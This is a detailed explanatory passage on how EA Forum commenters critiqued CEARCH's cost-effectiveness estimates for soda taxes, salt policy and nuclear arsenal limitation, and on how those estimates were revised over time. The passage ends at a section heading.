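# Reception and criticism of CEARCH's cost-effectiveness reports on the EA Forum

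## What did CEARCH publish, and what does "1,000 times GiveWell" mean?

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) is a small research and grantmaking organisation that tries to find the problems where donations would do the most good. Joel Tan, a former civil servant in Singapore, founded it in 2022 and runs it. CEARCH came out of a training programme for new charities. It began with a seed grant of USD 100,000 and has a team of two, according to *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*, a profile by the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship. It is best known for its cost-effectiveness analyses, which are models that estimate how much good a given sum of money does. Their subjects include tinnitus, salt, asteroids and nuclear war.

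CEARCH writes mainly for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out where money and effort help most. The EA Forum is the movement's main discussion site, where members post research and readers vote on it and debate it. Tan began posting CEARCH's work there in October 2022 and invited criticism of both the method and the results. Readers offered plenty, and Tan answered most of it in the comments.

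Tan (2022), in *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)*, the post that launched the organisation, argued that the EA movement had arrived at its three big causes (global health, animal welfare and AI risk) by historical accident. CEARCH would instead draw up a very long list of causes and assess them all the same way, in the hope of finding a "Cause X" every three years, meaning one orders of magnitude more important than the causes people already fund. The commenter calebp doubted the premise, since prominent people and organisations in EA had changed causes before and the search for new ones was as old as the movement. Tan replied that a thousand causes cannot be ranked against one another if a thousand people judge them, each with a different method. That is a reason to use a single scale, and CEARCH chose to measure causes against GiveWell.

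### The GiveWell yardstick

GiveWell researches charities that work on health and poverty in poor countries and recommends a handful of them to donors. GiveWell reports that the programmes it supported in 2021 included the distribution of insecticide-treated bed nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, as well as infant vaccinations. Many EA donors give to these top charities unless someone makes a better case for another. A multiple of GiveWell is therefore a claim about how much better an alternative is than these charities.

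CEARCH compares interventions as different as malaria nets, taxes and treaties by converting their effects into disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness, so a good programme averts DALYs. In early reports, Tan sometimes treated a DALY as a good thing that disease takes away. A reader, Matt Sharp, objected, and Tan conceded the mistake, which does not affect the arithmetic.

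CEARCH's *Marginal Expected Value of Educational Streaming Advocacy to Boost Productivity*, a spreadsheet on one of the other causes that Tan assessed, gives the baseline. CEARCH took GiveWell's cost of saving a life as of September 2022, roughly USD 4,601, and counted each death averted as 29.3 DALYs, which gives USD 157 per DALY, or 637 DALYs per USD 100,000. The multiples in the launch post imply nearly the same baseline. CEARCH's fungal-disease estimate was 1,104 DALYs per USD 100,000, or 1.7 times GiveWell, which puts GiveWell at about 650. Its asteroid estimate was 1,352 DALYs, or 2.1 times GiveWell, which puts GiveWell at about 644.

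The cost per life in that baseline is GiveWell's, but the 29.3 years lost per death is CEARCH's own judgement. It rests on a full healthy life expectancy of 63.69 years, a small deduction for very young infants (on the philosophical ground that they do not yet have preferences about going on living), and the assumption that the person saved is of median age in the population concerned. Someone who counted a child's death as 60 lost years would roughly double the baseline and so halve every multiple, even if they accepted CEARCH's analysis of soda and warheads.

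The cost per life saved is also imprecise. Among GiveWell's grants from 2021, one for malaria medicine in Burkina Faso had an estimated cost of USD 2,000 per life saved, and another had an estimated cost of USD 8,000. GiveWell considers its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and does not recommend charities based on them alone. This imprecision could not reduce a multiple of 1,000 to 1, but it matters much more for a cause with a multiple of 2.

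### The soda-tax calculation

CEARCH calls its result the marginal expected value, meaning the good that additional money can be expected to do. CEARCH wrote the formula as

MEV = t × Σ(p × m × s × c)

Here p is the probability that a benefit or harm occurs, m its moral weight per person, s the number of people affected at any one time, and c its persistence, or how long it would go on. The sum runs over every benefit and every harm, and the total is the number of DALYs at stake if the whole problem went away. The remaining term, t, is tractability: the share of the problem that a given sum of money solves. With that sum fixed at USD 100,000, the multiple is

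(DALYs at stake × share solved per USD 100,000) ÷ 637

*Shallow Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2* (Tan, 2023), posted on the Forum on 23 January 2023, made the phrase "1,000 times GiveWell" notorious. It modelled a campaign to reduce type 2 diabetes by persuading one government to put a 20% tax on sugary drinks.

Tan first estimated the DALYs at stake. Diabetes would cost the world 74.8 million DALYs in 2024, and Tan projected that burden to 2100 using past trends and United Nations population forecasts, then held it constant indefinitely. Tan discounted future years by 0.5% a year for the chance that a government repeals the tax, 0.07% for the chance of human extinction, and 0.1% for other risks. The discounted total was 344 times the 2024 burden. If the burden stayed at its 2024 level, the total would be only about 150 times that burden, so more than half of it depends on the forecast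 that diabetes will keep growing.

Multiplying 7.48 × 10^7 by 344 gives 2.57 × 10^10 DALYs of lost health. Tan added an economic loss, estimating that without diabetes, sufferers and their societies would gain the equivalent of doubling 163 million people's consumption for a year. Tan valued each doubling at 0.21 DALYs and multiplied by the same 344 years, which gives another 1.17 × 10^10 DALYs. The health and economic losses total 3.74 × 10^10 DALYs.

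Tan estimated that one campaign in one country would solve about 0.00004 of the problem. The estimate multiplies a 55% chance that the campaign succeeds by a 20% fall in sugary drink consumption, the share of diabetes that sugary drinks cause, and an average country's share of the world. Readers criticized the 55% figure within hours. Tan put the cost at USD 208,000, with USD 123,000 for the campaign and USD 85,000 for the government to run the tax. Tan reported the share solved per USD 100,000 as 0.00002, but reproducing the published result requires an unrounded figure of about 0.000017.

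| Step | Figure in the January 2023 report |
|---|---|
| DALYs at stake | 3.74 × 10^10 |
| Share solved per USD 100,000 | about 0.000017 |
| DALYs averted per USD 100,000 | 634,277 |
| GiveWell baseline | 637 |
| Multiple of GiveWell | 996, published as "around 1000x" |

This means soda-tax lobbying would avert a DALY for 16 cents, compared with USD 157 for a GiveWell charity. A USD 100,000 donation to a GiveWell charity averts about 22 deaths, while the same sum spent on the lobbying would do the equivalent of averting about 21,600.

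The comparison is between averages, though, and the two interventions differ greatly in how certain and how quick their benefits are. Money for bed nets buys many small, fairly dependable benefits, most of them within a few years. The soda-tax figure averages a 45% chance of achieving nothing with a 55% chance of a very large benefit spread over centuries. Large multiples arise in this method because the share of the problem solved, though minute, is multiplied by the entire future burden of a worldwide disease. A modest error in that share, such as one from an overconfident guess about politicians, therefore changes the estimate by hundreds of thousands of DALYs.

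### Three stages and a threshold

Tan had spent one week on that model. CEARCH gives every cause a week of desk research, which it calls the shallow stage. If the estimate is at least ten times GiveWell, the cause moves to a two-week intermediate stage with expert interviews. For causes that still score ten times or more, CEARCH planned a four-week deep stage with further interviews and, where useful, a commissioned survey or a quantitative model.

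David Mears, commenting on the launch post, calculated that researching a thousand causes a year at a week each would take 20 researchers. Tan replied that the original idea had been to spend a day or less on each cause, but that this had proved too short to read the literature, build a model, check it and write it up. According to the incubator's profile, CEARCH has a longlist of 650 causes and has researched about 20 of them.

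The threshold of 10 times GiveWell guards against optimistic estimates. Tan argued in 2022 that quick research tends to overestimate, so a cause that looks mediocre after a week is unlikely to look better after a month, and the time is better spent on the next candidate. Tan gave another reason in a May 2025 comment on *Deep Report on Hypertension* (Tan, 2023), which put salt-reduction policy at about 30 times GiveWell. Tan wrote that CEARCH's figures might be up to three times too high relative to GiveWell's, because GiveWell discounts more strictly. A cause that CEARCH scores at 10 may therefore be nearer 3, so a threshold of 10 still selects causes that are more cost-effective than GiveWell's benchmark.

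CEARCH keeps a running list of its results, from which these are a sample:

| Cause | DALYs averted per USD 100,000 | Multiple of GiveWell | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war: limiting arsenals | 3,341,695 | 5,000 | Shallow |
| Type 2 diabetes | 35,135 | 50 | Deep |
| Hypertension | 23,168 | 30 | Deep |
| Low physical activity | 12,065 | 10 | Intermediate |
| Productivity | 5,582 | 9 | Shallow |
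| Fungal disease | 1,104 | 2 | Shallow |
| Nuclear war: abolishing weapons | 248 | 0.4 | Shallow |
| Access to mental health drugs | 28 | 0.04 | Shallow |

Most of CEARCH's multiples are low. The list has 24 entries with a median of 3, and five are below 1, which means CEARCH estimates that a donor would do more good by buying bed nets. The first three estimates Tan announced, in the launch post, were 0.39 for nuclear abolition, 1.7 for fungal disease and 2.1 for asteroids, which suggests that CEARCH was not set on producing startling numbers. Arsenal limitation is now the only entry above 50, although CEARCH once put soda taxes at about 1,000 and salt policy at about 300, based on a week's work each.

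Entries that reach the threshold of 10 also don't automatically move past the shallow stage. Five of the ten that reach it never have, including arsenal limitation, which has the largest number on the list (5,000).

CEARCH also rounds its multiples heavily. Dividing 3,341,695 by 637 gives about 5,250, which CEARCH lists as 5,000. The same calculation gives 55 for diabetes and 36 for hypertension, which are listed as 50 and 30. Ordinary rounding would have taken 36 up to 40, so CEARCH either rounds down or has since moved to a higher baseline. The August 2025 revision of *Deep Report on Diabetes* (Tan, 2023) gives 40,422 DALYs rather than 35,135, but still puts the multiple at around 50 times GiveWell. A gap between 30 and 50 therefore means very little, although one between 0.4 and 50 probably means something.

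### What Tan warned readers about

Tan acknowledged that the early work was thin. In the "Caveats" section of the soda-tax report, Tan wrote that it was based on one week of desk research, that no expert had contributed, and that high confidence would be possible only after the later stages. Tan added that the headline figure "will almost certainly fall" with deeper research, citing past experience and a statistical effect known as the optimizer's curse.

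The curse arises because every estimate contains some error, and the options that score highest tend to be those whose errors raised their scores. Suppose that twenty causes were all exactly as good as GiveWell's charities, and that each estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate would still be close to 10 times GiveWell, purely because of error. Closer study removes error, so the top cause's score drops even when nobody has been careless or biased. The effect grows with the size of the errors and the length of the list, and CEARCH planned to make rough estimates for a very long list.

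Tan had given a different explanation in November 2022, when a reader of the launch post asked why shallow research would overestimate cost-effectiveness. A more detailed model splits the path from donation to result into more steps, each of which can fail, so the estimated probability of success falls. More detail also adds side benefits, but these are usually smaller and less certain than the main health effect. Under this explanation, the drop doesn't depend on having selected the causes that looked best, so estimates for mediocre causes would fall too.

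The warnings are hard to reconcile with calling the figure an expected value. If 634,277 DALYs were the expected value of spending USD 100,000, further research would be as likely to push it up as down, on average. An author who is nearly certain that a figure will drop already believes in a lower one. Tan did not give that lower figure in the January report, and readers had no way to work it out from the published one. "Around 1000x" appeared in the opening sentence of the summary, and the caveats came after the discussion of the problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability.

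In April 2023 a commenter, Wayne Chang, told Tan that the 1,000 figure had raised a red flag. Tan replied on 17 April that nobody should expect the cause to be literally a thousand times better than GiveWell. He added that shallow reports were for CEARCH's internal use in deciding what to study next, and that publishing them "probably isn't useful, insofar as it can be misleading." A week later, in *Intermediate Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2*, Tan (2023) replaced the 1,000 with 20, expressed "reasonable confidence" in the result, and again predicted that the estimate would fall further. Instead, it rose to about 50 at the deep stage. In CEARCH's list, most of the shallow results that came afterwards link only to a spreadsheet, whereas the earlier ones link to a written report.

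## Why did the soda-tax and salt estimates fall so far?

CEARCH's soda-tax estimate fell from about 1,000 times GiveWell to 20 in three months. Its salt estimate also fell. Tan (2022), in *Shallow Report on Hypertension*, put a campaign for a salt tax at 300 times GiveWell, and CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Hypertension*, which came out by April 2023, cut that to 80. Readers had objected to the odds of success, to the assumption that governments would never act without a campaign, and to the way CEARCH counted costs. CEARCH changed how it handled the first two but largely kept its way of counting costs. Both estimates changed again at the deep stage.

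| Version | DALYs averted per USD 100,000 | Multiple of GiveWell | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soda, January 2023 (shallow) | 634,277 | 1,000 | 55% |
| Soda, April 2023 (intermediate) | 11,036 | 20 | 7% |
| Soda, October 2023 (deep) | 78,647 | 143, by a reader's calculation | 8% in a later revision |
| Soda, August 2025 (deep, revised) | 40,422 | 50 | 9% |
| Salt, November 2022 (shallow) | 190,927 | 300 | 13% |
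| Salt, by April 2023 (intermediate) | 49,419 | 80 | 3% |
| Salt, October 2023 (deep) | 36,620 | at least 10 | 6% |
| Salt, August 2025 (deep, revised) | 23,168 | 30 | 9% |

### The odds of winning a tax

The 55% in the first soda report was the average of an outside view, an estimate based on the track record of similar cases, and an inside view, an estimate based on the particular case. For the outside view, Tan looked at past attempts to raise soda taxes, about 90% of which had succeeded, and at the records of salt and tobacco taxes. He gave the soda record the most weight and arrived at 77%. For the inside view, he thought the odds were better than 10% because many countries already had soda taxes, but worse than even because lobbying is hard, and he settled on 33%. In the model, the campaign had one year to win or give up.

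Charles Dillon replied within three hours after the report came out. Dillon found a 55% chance of changing national tax law in a year for USD 208,000 implausible, suspected the method behind it, and suggested checking the figure against the cost of lobbying in the United States and how often new regulations pass there. Another commenter, Rina, thought the problem was general, since policy projects look good in these models because a law reaches so many people, and few analysts properly discount for the likelihood of failure or the cost of lobbying over several years.

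Tan agreed that the estimate could be too optimistic and blamed selection bias. He thought that campaigners try for a tax where the politics already favour one, and that newspapers report the taxes that pass but not the proposals that ministries drop. But he rejected the comparison with American lobbying. He said the typical campaign would be a nonprofit talking to officials in a low- or middle-income country, where he thought governments defer to nonprofits more than Western ones do. This is a reasonable point about costs, but he was guessing about the odds of success, and neither side had data.

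Selection bias explains only part of the error. If Tan had used only his inside view, without the track record, the multiple would have dropped from 1,000 to about 600. His inside view of 33%, which drew on his public-sector experience, was still nearly five times the 7% he adopted in April 2023. He reached the lower figure after interviewing experts, adding the general track record of lobbying and giving more weight to industry opposition.

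The estimated chance of a salt campaign succeeding fell and then recovered most of the way. Tan described the early 2023 estimate of 3% as what an organisation might expect if it campaigned for three years in each of 33 countries and won in one. By August 2025 the estimate was 9%, which is close to two others. Fairless (2024), in a study for Charity Entrepreneurship, put the chance of both passing and properly implementing a salt policy at about 10% per attempt. Tan reported in May 2025 that CEARCH had also found about 10% when it reviewed the campaigns of two large organisations at the request of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

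These estimates are not fully independent. CEARCH produced two of them and advised Fairless, suggesting a success rate of 15%. Fairless also expected few failed campaigns to have been written up, the same bias that inflated the original soda record. A success rate near 10% is much more plausible than 55%, but it could still be too high.

### Would governments have acted anyway?

In April 2023 Wayne Chang pointed out that the soda model counted benefits from the campaign to 2100 and beyond, as though the country would otherwise never have taxed sugary drinks. Many countries were adopting such taxes without help from EA donors. Chang guessed that a typical government would adopt one within ten years, so a campaign should get credit only for those years. The report had counted benefits worth 344 times the 2024 burden, and cutting that to about ten times would by itself have reduced the multiple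 from 1,000 to around 30.

Tan replied that Chang was right and that the next version would include a discount for merely speeding up a tax. But he added that if a campaign wins a tax and the government later raises it on the schedule it would have followed anyway, the rate stays permanently higher than it would have been, and the campaign deserves credit for longer. Tan thought the truth lay between the two scenarios but said he usually modelled the less favourable one, in which the campaign's tax only replaces a later tax.

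To set the discount, CEARCH divided the number of years in which countries had adopted a policy by the number in which they could have. This gave a yearly chance of adoption of about 2% for soda taxes in the April 2023 report and 1% at the deep stage. For salt policies, it gave 0.8% and then 1%. If a country has a constant 2% chance of adopting a tax each year, the average wait is 50 years and the chance of adoption within ten years is 18%. At 1%, the average wait is 100 years and the ten-year chance is 10%. On these figures, Chang's guess was much too short for the average country, and the right correction was much smaller than Chang implied. With a constant disease burden, the discounts already in the model left about 150 years of benefit. Adding a 2% yearly chance of adoption reduces this to 37 years, and adding 1% reduces it to 60.

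More recent counts give some support to Chang. The Global Food Research Program's *Fiscal policies* (2026), a map from the University of North Carolina, shows 83 national taxes on sweetened drinks in force by March 2026, equal to 43% of the 193 countries in CEARCH's model. If each country without a tax had a 1% chance of adopting one each year, reaching that share from zero would take about 56 years. At 2%, it would take about 28. An average that includes decades when hardly any government considered such a tax will understate the current pace.

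Using an average country is also a problem. A sensible campaigner goes where a tax looks winnable, and those countries are the most likely to have passed one soon anyway. CEARCH's rates probably fit the typical country better than Chang's guess of a ten-year wait, but in the countries a campaign would choose, the wait could be much closer to ten years.

### Whose costs count?

Chang then raised a broader objection, based on a comparison with the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity that persuades governments to ban lead paint. LEEP also works through legislation on a large and neglected problem, and it has an unusually good record, yet Chang put it at no more than about 10 times GiveWell. Chang asked why CEARCH's estimate was another hundred times higher, and suspected that CEARCH was using a less strict standard than GiveWell's.

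Tan replied that 100 times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness was possible in principle, because diseases like diabetes grow as countries get richer, governments act on an enormous scale, their money would otherwise have done less good than a donor's, and policies tend to last. But most of these reasons also apply to lead paint. Only the growth of the disease clearly distinguishes the two cases, and it could not account for a factor of 100. The later revisions addressed Chang's objection better than Tan's reply did, because they removed most of the gap.

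CEARCH's treatment of government money matters most here. Sophie, a commenter on the intermediate salt report, objected that CEARCH counted all the benefits of salt policies but only the costs of the small charity that lobbied for them. Governments would have to pay for media campaigns, and manufacturers would have to change recipes and packaging. A bed-net charity, by contrast, pays for the whole programme behind its results. Sophie also found problems with the charity costs. The USD 600,000 that CEARCH had used for Resolve to Save Lives, a global health organisation, came from accounts that covered a COVID-19 project and no salt work, and a London university was covering some of another sampled charity's costs.

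Tan thanked Sophie for the corrections and explained that the model did include government costs, using World Health Organization figures of about three cents per person for a package of salt measures. CEARCH then multiplied these costs by the campaign's chance of success, since a government spends nothing on a policy that never passes. It reduced them again because the government would otherwise have spent the money on something less valuable than a GiveWell charity. Tan did not address the costs to manufacturers in the reply.

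The second reduction is very large, as the January 2023 soda report shows. Tan started from an estimate that a soda tax costs the United States USD 430 million to run over ten years. At the same cost per person, an average country of about 41 million people would spend about USD 53 million, or USD 29 million after allowing for the 55% chance of success. The model counted only USD 85,000, so each government dollar counted for less than a third of a cent. If Tan had counted government money in full, the multiple of 1,000 would have been about 7.

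Tan acknowledged in the first salt report that the result depended on heavily discounting government spending. Without the discount, he wrote, salt taxes would still be roughly ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. Some discount is clearly right, because a government that saves money does not donate it to a bed-net charity. The right size is less clear, and Tan conceded to Sophie that the argument for discounting is weaker when a campaign draws on the budgets of poor African governments. This matters more now that CEARCH's deep reports have turned towards charities in poorer countries.

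GiveWell's work on salt is also open to part of Sophie's objection. Its *Dietary Salt Modification for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) gives a preliminary cost of USD 855 per death averted. This figure is a grant of USD 9.7 million divided by 11,348 deaths, and it excludes what governments, shops or households would spend.

Tan eventually accepted that CEARCH's models were more generous than GiveWell's. In May 2025 Tan put the nominal value of CEARCH's health grants at 30 to 50 times GiveWell, but gave 9 to 15 times as a more conservative guess. The lower estimate allows for a possible threefold inflation, a figure CEARCH got by internally comparing its models with GiveWell's. That estimate, made two years after Chang's question, puts soda taxes in the same range as Chang's figure for LEEP.

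Even a shared figure can produce different multiples. When GiveWell's salt report came out, Tan described the result as about five times GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell rated the programme at 14 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households, which is only 1.4 times its funding bar of 10. Tan probably compared costs per death averted, since CEARCH's baseline of USD 4,601 is 5.4 times USD 855. GiveWell values averting a typical cardiovascular death about a quarter as much as averting the death of a child under five, because the people saved are older, and a quarter of 5.4 is close to 1.4. GiveWell also modelled a different programme, attributing about 77% of the benefit to replacing ordinary salt with a potassium-enriched substitute and only 23% to people eating less salt. Its estimate therefore supports work on salt in general but is a weak test of CEARCH's figure for lobbying.

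### Adding up the revisions

The soda estimate fell by a factor of 57 between January and April 2023. The lower chance of success accounts for a factor of about 8. The DALYs at stake fell from 37.4 billion to 14.7 billion, a factor of 2.5, and the speeding-up discount may be responsible for much of that. Together these explain a factor of about 20, which leaves a factor of nearly 3. In the same revision, Tan lengthened the campaign from one year to three, which would roughly explain the rest if costs rose in proportion. The match is partly luck, because Tan also added food labelling and a media campaign to the tax, which raised the estimate, and allowed for the delay before health improves, which lowered it. CEARCH did not publish the size of each effect.

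The salt estimate fell by a factor of only 4 at the same stage, although its success rate fell by more than that and its campaign also went from one year to three. It fell less because CEARCH modelled a wider package of policies and forecast a larger future burden of disease. In the first report, CEARCH had modelled one tax, which would cut sodium intake by 67 milligrams per person per day. It now modelled five policies that would together cut intake by 951 milligrams, fourteen times as much. Without those changes, the salt estimate would have fallen roughly as much as the soda estimate. At the deep stage, CEARCH lowered its estimate of the combined effect to 414 milligrams.

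The soda estimate then rose in the deep report, published in October 2023. That day, Vasco Grilo noticed that its 78,647 DALYs per USD 100,000 was seven times the April figure. Grilo calculated a multiple of 143 by scaling up the rounded multiple of 20, though dividing by CEARCH's usual baseline of 637 gives 123. Grilo asked why the estimate had risen when CEARCH had predicted that it would almost certainly fall.

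Tan gave two main reasons for the rise. CEARCH now assumed that donors would fund campaigns in the most promising countries, where it thought money went about seven times as far as in the average country. It had also switched from the budgets of big international charities to those of small local ones, which pay lower salaries and often already know the officials. Country targeting alone would account for the entire rise, so the other changes must have roughly cancelled out. For an average country, the estimate was still about 18 times GiveWell. In the October 2023 salt estimate, targeting raised the figure about fourfold. Without it, the figure would have dropped from 49,419 DALYs to around 9,000.

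Donors can choose where to give, so counting the gain from choosing well is legitimate, but the size of that gain is much harder to know. Fairless estimated that salt advocacy would avert 866 DALYs per USD 1,000 in Indonesia and 13.8 in Georgia, a 63-fold difference. However, the 90% interval for Indonesia ran from slightly below zero to 3,045. Picking the best countries using estimates this rough also reintroduces the optimizer's curse.

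The last soda revision is the least well explained. The multiple fell between March 2024, when Grilo was still quoting 155, and late May 2025, when both Grilo and Tan were using figures around 50. CEARCH published lists of changes for the intermediate reports but not for this revision. Two inputs are visibly lower. The yearly burden of type 2 diabetes fell from about 90 million DALYs to 81 million, and the share of diabetes that would disappear if nobody drank soda fell from roughly 3.9% to 3%. Together these changes would reduce 78,647 DALYs to about 55,000, still well above the 40,422 in the August 2025 text.

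The probable cause is a change in the underlying data. CEARCH takes its disease figures from the Global Burden of Disease, a large international study updated every few years. In May 2025 Tan complained that the study's estimates of the harm from sugary drinks had "changed wildly" between editions, and that CEARCH could not tell how or why the method had changed. If the new data caused the final drop to 50, the Forum's criticism had little to do with it, and another edition could raise or lower the figure again.

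### What funders did

Charity Entrepreneurship took up the salt work first. In February 2024 Fairless recommended that it help found a nonprofit to press governments and food companies to cut the salt in processed food, and advertised for founders. The recommendation credited Tan's "extensive support" and CEARCH's earlier research, so it was only partly an independent check on CEARCH's work. Fairless preferred limits on the salt content of food to the salt tax CEARCH had started with. Tan had come to a similar view because voters resent a tax more than a rule for manufacturers.

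By May 2025, CEARCH and the donors it advises had given only USD 150,000 to salt projects and USD 63,000 to soda taxes. The soda-tax money funded help with enforcement and company compliance, which is probably less risky than the lobbying in CEARCH's model. Tan said CEARCH had managed to direct only about USD 100,000 a year to this area, compared with roughly ten times as much for a partner's work on mental health. He attributed this to risk, because most campaigns fail and many donors are uncomfortable funding work that is worthwhile only on average.

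GiveWell has moved slowly towards funding salt reduction. Its nutrition team had contacted Tan about salt policy by March 2024, and by May 2025 it had run internal estimates for soda taxes as well. According to Tan, GiveWell's main worry about soda taxes was the same unstable burden data. In September 2025, Tan reported that GiveWell had granted Resolve to Save Lives USD 700,000 for salt reduction in China. CEARCH had earlier recommended the group for its work elsewhere in Asia.

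The topic was still marginal for GiveWell in May 2026. GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) sets a target of at least USD 500 million in grants for the year. It describes a "light-touch approach" to preventing cardiovascular disease, in which GiveWell follows existing leads and pays others to scope the area, aiming to make grants in later years. It lists hypertension among the causes that another team might explore and does not mention soda taxes.

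## Can a nuclear policy campaign be compared with malaria nets?

The soda and salt estimates fell once Tan had spent more than a week on them, but he never revisited the largest estimate. On 21 February 2023, CEARCH estimated that lobbying for smaller nuclear arsenals was about 5,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell. A few months earlier, Tan had put lobbying for the abolition of nuclear weapons at 0.4 times. A donor who believed both figures would reject the abolition campaign and prefer arsenal reduction to everything else on CEARCH's list.

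Tan (2023), in *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)*, estimated that an average nuclear war would kill 3.22 billion people, about 100 million from the weapons themselves and the rest from starvation in a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail. Tan put the chance of such a war at 0.6% a year. He counted the benefit of removing the risk as lasting 52 years after discounts, mainly for a 2% yearly chance that an arms treaty collapses. Including injuries and lost income, the DALYs at stake came to 3.88 × 10^10, almost the same as in the first soda report.

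Nuclear weapons may also prevent conventional wars, and Tan subtracted the expected harm from losing that protection. This harm was less than 0.001% of the benefit, partly because he assumed that a conventional war would kill about 311,000 people, the average for the past century. A war between great powers could kill far more, but even 50 million deaths would raise the harm to only about 0.1% of the benefit.

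Vasco Grilo questioned some of these inputs in March 2023. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus implied a yearly chance of nuclear war of about 0.27%, and Grilo estimated that famine after a war between NATO and Russia would kill 2.4 billion people, compared with Tan's estimate of 5.45 billion. Using either figure alone would cut the multiple roughly in half, but the campaign's chance of success affects the multiple far more.

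### One in six, or one in 48 million

The campaign would persuade the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to about 350 warheads each, roughly what China had at the time, and persuade China not to build more. Tan put the cost at USD 17.6 million over ten years, the midpoint between what the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) would spend in a decade and the cost of a hypothetical team of 30.

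For the outside view, Tan looked at past treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He divided the number of years in which the great powers signed a treaty by the number in which they could have signed one, and got 17%. For the inside view, he guessed the chance of persuading each country if the other two agreed: 0.7% for the United States, 0.3% for China and 0.1% for Russia. Multiplying these gives 0.0000021%, or one in 48 million.

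Tan doubted the 17% because governments tend to negotiate when the politics already favour a deal, and a charity would first have to get them to negotiate. He gave more weight to the inside view and settled on 1.5%.

Tan evidently gave the inside view ten times the weight of the 17% estimate, because 17% divided by 11 is 1.5%. The inside view is so small that the average would be the same if he had put the chance at zero. It affected the result only because its weight reduced the contribution of the other estimate.

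The published arithmetic also seems to contain a mistake. Tan estimated that the limits would remove 48% of the expected harm, so a 1.5% chance of success means solving about 0.7% of the problem in expectation. Spread over USD 17.6 million, that is 0.00004 of the problem per USD 100,000. Tan reported 0.00009, which is the result if the 48% is left out. Including the 48% would lower the multiple from about 5,000 to about 2,500.

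The gap between the two nuclear reports comes from the odds of success, which Tan had put at 0.000016% for abolition. He justified the higher odds for arms limits by noting that Moscow had signed many such treaties, whereas countries had given up their weapons only in unusual circumstances, such as the end of apartheid in South Africa. That difference is real, but Tan had also changed which track record he used. For abolition, he relied almost entirely on the record of ICAN, which had not persuaded any nuclear power to disarm. In the second report, he used ICAN's record only to estimate the cost.

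The inside views moved in the opposite direction. In the abolition report, Tan had given the United States a 10% chance of scrapping its weapons if its rivals did the same, and Russia and China 1% each. Multiplied together, these guesses give a 0.001% chance that all three scrap their arsenals, nearly 500 times the 0.0000021% chance that they limit them. Tan can't have meant that, which suggests that the 0.0000021% was a very loose guess.

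### Which average?

David Denkenberger objected to the averaging within a week. He co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He argued that the geometric mean is more appropriate when two estimates differ this much, because the larger one dominates the arithmetic mean. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 0.006%. With weights like Tan's, Denkenberger put it at about 0.00001% and thought the campaign would then do much worse than GiveWell's charities. In March 2024, Grilo did the exact calculation and got 3.12% of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness.

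| Method | Chance of success | Multiple of GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Outside view alone | 17% | 60,000 |
| Arithmetic mean, inside view weighted ten to one (Tan) | 1.5% | 5,000 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.006% | 20 |
| Geometric mean, inside view weighted ten to one (Grilo) | 0.000009% | 0.03 |
| Inside view alone | 0.0000021% | 0.007 |

The campaign still scores about 20 under the geometric mean with equal weights. It drops below GiveWell only when the geometric mean is combined with the heavy weight on the inside view.

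There is a good argument for Tan's arithmetic. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that the treaty record is the right guide, in which case the campaign has a 17% chance of success. Otherwise the pessimistic reasoning is right and the campaign has almost no chance. The overall chance is then about 17% divided by 11, or 1.5%, however small the pessimistic estimate is. A geometric mean would be zero if either estimate were zero, regardless of the evidence for the other. It works better when both estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity and either could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

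But the argument only works if the 17% deserves a 1 in 11 chance of being right, and I can't see why it would.

The treaty record covers governments that were already negotiating, not a charity starting from nothing, and few of the treaties in it required cuts this deep. A donor could accept the arithmetic mean and still give the treaty record a weight of 1 in 1,000, which would make the campaign about 60 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. The campaign would be equally cost-effective if its chance of success were about 1 in 350,000, or 1 in 170,000 with the missing 48% restored. A donor can't use any track record to determine whether the true chance is above or below that level.

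The inside view is probably too low as well. Denkenberger added on 1 March 2023 that the three countries' decisions may be correlated, which would make a joint agreement more likely, and that cuts by even one country would reduce the damage considerably. If Russia has a 0.1% chance of agreeing, and each of the others then has a 10% chance of following, the joint chance is 0.001%, almost 500 times Tan's figure. The campaign would then be at 3 or 4 times GiveWell on the inside view alone, and at 8 or 9 times using Grilo's weighted geometric mean. A modest change in one assumption about diplomacy would therefore reverse Grilo's result.

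The 0.6% yearly chance of war raises the same problem. Tan averaged five estimates. Four were between 0.39% and 2.21%, and the fifth, his own inside view, was 0.00003%. A geometric mean with the same weights would give about 0.03%, a twentieth of the published figure. The geometric mean would be the worse choice here because it would give Tan's low estimate a great deal of influence, and that estimate was badly reasoned. It started from the assumption that NATO and Russia are no more likely to fight than any two countries picked at random.

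Tan wrote in the report that the result was robust because the tractability estimate could fall by "three whole magnitudes" and still leave the campaign comfortably ahead of GiveWell. The arithmetic is right, but a thousandfold cut leaves a multiple of 5, which is below CEARCH's own threshold of 10. A thousandfold margin is also small when the two estimates behind the 1.5% differ by a factor of eight million. Replacing Tan's average with Grilo's cuts the estimated chance of success by a factor of about 170,000.

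Tan called Denkenberger's objection a good point in February 2023 and said he was still thinking about it. By March 2024 he preferred geometric means for estimates that differ because of their methods, and arithmetic means for estimates that reflect real differences, such as a programme that affects some people more than others. Outside and inside views differ in method, so by this rule Tan should have used the geometric mean. He did not recalculate the result, and told Grilo that the report was out of date.

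In May 2025, Grilo asked whether CEARCH would ever study arsenal limitation further. Tan replied that CEARCH had dropped the work about two years earlier. He could not remember exactly why, but recalled doubts about tractability and a suspicion that the estimate would fall, perhaps by a couple of orders of magnitude, because it was so sensitive to "even small methodological changes." That sensitivity is hard to reconcile with calling the result robust.

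### Which people count?

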